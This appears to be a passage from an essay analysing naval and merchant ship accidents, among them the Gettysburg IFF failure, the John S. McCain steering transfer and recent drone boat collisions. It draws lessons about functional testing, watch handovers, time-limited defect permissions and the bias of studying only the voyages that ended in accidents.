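U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors, all human: too little training with the rest of the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (colleagues speaking up when they see a mistake), and a lack of cohesion across the group. This summary doesn't mention faulty equipment.

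The Navy released the full investigation in redacted form. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found important systems had been failing for weeks. The performance of Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share data, had "noticeably degraded", with regular outages. The Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system had also failed several times, and the strike group had left the problem essentially unaddressed.

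The *Gettysburg* had entered the theatre only four days before the shootdown, so some of this trouble must have started earlier. Its arrival was therefore a natural time for the strike group to decide whether the ship was fit for the mission or needed restrictions. The group would have been under considerable pressure to carry on, because Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023.

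A new watch took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning to the carrier, and its members didn't know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although investigators identified several other signs that they were friendly.

IFF sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. If there is no reply, the aircraft may be hostile, but its transponder or the ship's own equipment may also have failed. The worse the equipment is working, the less a missing reply indicates that the aircraft is hostile.

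Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of the aircraft near a ship are friendly and that hostile aircraft never answer. A healthy IFF fails to get an answer from 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, while a faulty one fails with half of them. Out of 1,000 aircraft:

| | Friendly, no answer | Hostile, no answer | Chance that an unanswered contact is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy IFF | 9 | 100 | 8% |
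| Faulty IFF | 450 | 100 | 82% |

An unanswered contact looks the same on the screen whether the equipment is healthy or faulty. An operator who believes the equipment is healthy has good reason to suspect the contact, while one who knows about the fault should assume it is probably friendly. A one-sentence warning about the fault at the change of watch could therefore have reversed how the operators interpreted what they saw.

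Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. They found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs or not voiced their concerns, and they mostly blamed the commanding officer, who decided to fire. These findings are compatible with the Navy's summary, since a crew that had trained more with the carrier's aircraft might have known what the faulty system looked like in use. But someone who read only the summary would conclude that the remedy was training, and might never ask why a ship with a failing IFF had no restriction on using it. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell how much the equipment contributed.

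The daily weapons test would not have helped, because the crew are supposed to shoot at its artificial target. Each time the carrier launched aircraft, the cruiser's crew could have run a better check by counting how many of the jets their IFF identified. If it missed 5 out of 10, they could have given the next watch that figure.

### USS *John S. McCain* and the steering that still worked

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The crew believed they had lost steering. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the steering had not failed, and a different station on the bridge was controlling it.

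One sailor was handling both the wheel and the engine controls and had trouble holding the course. The captain ordered a second sailor at the neighbouring station to take over the engines. While transferring the engine controls, the watch also transferred the steering by mistake. The sailor at the wheel found that it had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

The ship began to turn to port. When the captain ordered a lower speed, only one of the two propeller shafts slowed at first, because the crew hadn't linked the two throttles on the screen. This made the ship turn further. About three minutes after the report of lost steering, the ship crossed in front of the tanker.

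The crew were steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard. It let one station take control from another without the other's agreement, so the sailor at the station losing control might not notice the transfer.

The Navy could have known beforehand that the watch was poorly prepared. Several sailors were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system and had too little training on the destroyer's system. The investigators identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. They listed the backup mode as a contributing factor.

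This ship would have passed a standard steering test, since the rudder moved correctly from every station. To catch the problem, the people about to go on watch would have had to transfer control between stations as part of the test. They could have passed the steering back and forth in each mode at the pier, where a mistake would have been harmless, while an observer asked after every step who had control.

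This problem is likely to be more common on uncrewed ships. Control may pass between the autonomous control system, a remote station, a second remote station and people aboard for the harbour passage. If each of these four stations can take over from any other, there are 12 possible transfers, or 24 if each must be tested in two modes. Each takes a minute or so to try, so testing them all adds modestly to the length of a departure test.

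### Accidents during trials

A vessel on trial can endanger others even if its own machinery passes its checks. In August 2024, *VICAR 602* cut a rowing boat in half during a 72-hour endurance test. The vessel's collision avoidance was switched off, two people were on watch instead of three, and the test site was unapproved.

Somebody could have found all three problems before the start by looking at a setting, counting the people and reading the site approval. The problems also made one another worse. Suppose the automatic system and the human lookout would each miss 1 small boat in 50. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss the same boat 1 time in 2,500. Switching off the automatic system raises this to 1 in 50, even before the loss of a lookout. A suitable site also matters more when the other protections are weaker.

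The case also shows a risk of longer trials. An endurance test has to last for days to reveal slow faults, and the longer the vessel is out, the more likely it is to encounter other people. A team planning such a test should do a go/no-go check for the trial and decide beforehand which missing protections would stop it.

The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats in mid-2025. In one, a crewed support boat was towing an uncrewed craft when the craft's engine started. The uncrewed craft accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the craft had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction was responsible. It halted the training to review safety and said it was adding procedures.

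A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat ran into the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. Saronic made one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies made the other.

Much less is known about these accidents than about the *Dali*. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), a summary of the Reuters report, mentions software problems, failed communications and human error, but doesn't establish which caused which accident. It also mentions a need for better coordination between the boats' own systems and outside software. Roa's distinction between two layers of control is important here because a command can be correct in one layer and dangerous in the other, for example when the boat is under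 tow.

A crew can prevent a repeat of the tow accident without knowing where the command came from. Before the tow, they disconnect the engine's starting circuit or shut off its fuel, then send a start command and confirm that the engine doesn't start. To help prevent a similar collision, a team could stop one boat unexpectedly in a simulator, and later in open water with plenty of room, and check that the others keep clear. They could also agree that when one boat stalls, every other boat stops until somebody has diagnosed the fault, because diagnosis takes attention away from everything else that is moving.

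### When more checking would have helped

Saying that "they knew" about a fault can mean very different things, because an engineer may be familiar with a fault that the company does not know about and the next watch cannot see.

| Problem | Who knew beforehand | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Dali*: loose wire | Nobody | A check that could find it, such as days of running or perhaps an infrared survey |
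| *Dali*: slow recovery from a blackout | The crew knew some of the settings, but probably not their combined effect | A timed blackout test |
| *Dali*: fuel pump | Two chief engineers, with written notice to the company | A decision |
| *Gettysburg*: failing IFF | The strike group, but not the new watch | A handover and a restriction on use |
| *John S. McCain*: accidental transfer of steering | Apparently nobody on the bridge | Practice with the transfer |
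| *VICAR 602*: missing protections | Presumably the people running the test | A rule that stopped the test |
| Towed drone boat: engine start | Unclear | Isolation of the engine, with a test that it worked |
| Stalled drone boat | The officials working on it | A rule for the other boats |

Another check would have helped most with the *Dali*'s recovery, the destroyer's steering and the tow. Each needed a functional test of a situation people rarely practise, such as losing power, handing over control or receiving a command at the wrong time. Testing the rudder, the generators and the radio link separately would have missed these problems.

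For the fuel pump, the IFF and *VICAR 602*, more testing would mostly have confirmed what somebody already knew. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had failed repeatedly, and each failure could have prompted a decision. Responding to such an accident by adding 20 items to the departure checklist may even make things worse, because busy people have more entries to get through and can more easily miss the one that matters.

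A more useful approach would be to put an expiry date on permission to operate with a known fault. The *Dali*'s chief engineer, for example, could have been allowed to use the flushing pump for two weeks, after which the ship could not sail until a named manager had renewed the permission or arranged the cleaning. A new chief engineer would then have had a deadline to meet instead of continuing the practice out of habit. The record should also say how the fault affects the person on watch. An operator who reads "IFF degraded" has to work out the consequence in seconds, so the record should state it directly, as in "no reply does not mean hostile".

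### Knowing how the story ends

Investigators know which fault led to the accident, and this makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. By the evening of 25 March, the *Dali* had blacked out twice, but the crew had an explanation for both blackouts and power was back. After an investigation of some 20 months, the NTSB concluded that the blackouts hadn't made the ship unfit to leave, although leaving looks like a mistake to someone who knows that it then hit a bridge. Even if the crew had stayed another day at the pier and kept that transformer running, the chance of exposing the loose wire would have been only about one in three.

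Criticism of the fuel pump is fairer because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Relying on a single pump that can't restart by itself was already a poor choice on 24 March. Investigators can guard against hindsight by asking whether a decision would still look wrong if the ship had arrived safely.

A company could test its own judgement in the same way. It would take the departure records of 20 voyages, one of which ended in an accident, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and give them to experienced engineers. If the engineers would have stopped the accident voyage and only one or two others, the records contained a usable warning. If they would have stopped 15 of the 20, the warning signs were too common to be much use in deciding which ships to hold back.

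### The ships that came home

Accident reports have another limitation, which careful investigation can't remove. They cover only the voyages that went wrong. Suppose that a fleet makes 10,000 voyages and has 10 accidents, and that 8 of the ships in those accidents had sailed with a known fault. That sounds damning, but it depends on how many of the other ships also had one:

| | 1,000 voyages began with a known fault | 8,000 voyages began with a known fault |
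|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a known fault | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 8 in 8,000 (0.1%) |
| Accidents without one | 2 in 9,000 (0.02%) | 2 in 2,000 (0.1%) |
| Effect of a known fault on the risk | 36 times as high | None |

The ten accident reports would be identical in both columns. The difference lies entirely in the voyages that nobody investigated.

The *Dali* had run on its flushing pump for at least seven months without an accident, and the crew of at least one other Synergy ship occasionally used theirs in the same way. The pump mattered only after a blackout, so those months don't show that the practice was sound. But a company that judged the practice by counting accidents would have had no reason to worry about it.

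Like IMCA's reports, larger databases leave out the number of voyages, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. For example, the US Coast Guard gave the NTSB the records of 94,218 completed casualty investigations from 2002 to 2023. In 2,405 of them the casualty began with a loss of power, and in another 11,196 with a loss or reduction of propulsion or steering. Together these make up about 14 per cent of the casualties.

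Even the causes are uncertain. The same records contain 328 cases of large ocean-going vessels hitting bridges. Investigators cited a loss of power or propulsion in 15 of these, or about 5 per cent. For another 79, the reports gave no cause or listed it as unknown. If all 79 also involved a loss of power or propulsion, the share would be 29 per cent.

Publicity adds a further bias. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* notes that people regularly cause collisions, but those involving uncrewed boats have attracted extra attention. Two widely reported accidents in one summer therefore can't show whether drone boats collide more often than crewed boats.

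Accident investigations leave out voyages that began with a known defect and ended without an accident, but an operator can easily collect this evidence. Each time a ship sails with an accepted defect, someone records the defect, the restriction and the expected consequence. When the ship returns, they add whether the defect got worse, whether the crew kept to the restriction, and whether anything else failed that the defect would have made dangerous. For example, a voyage on a single fuel pump tests that weakness only if there is a blackout. If the ship recovers from the blackout only because an engineer happened to be next to the pump, it has come close to an accident, and the record deserves the same attention as an accident report.
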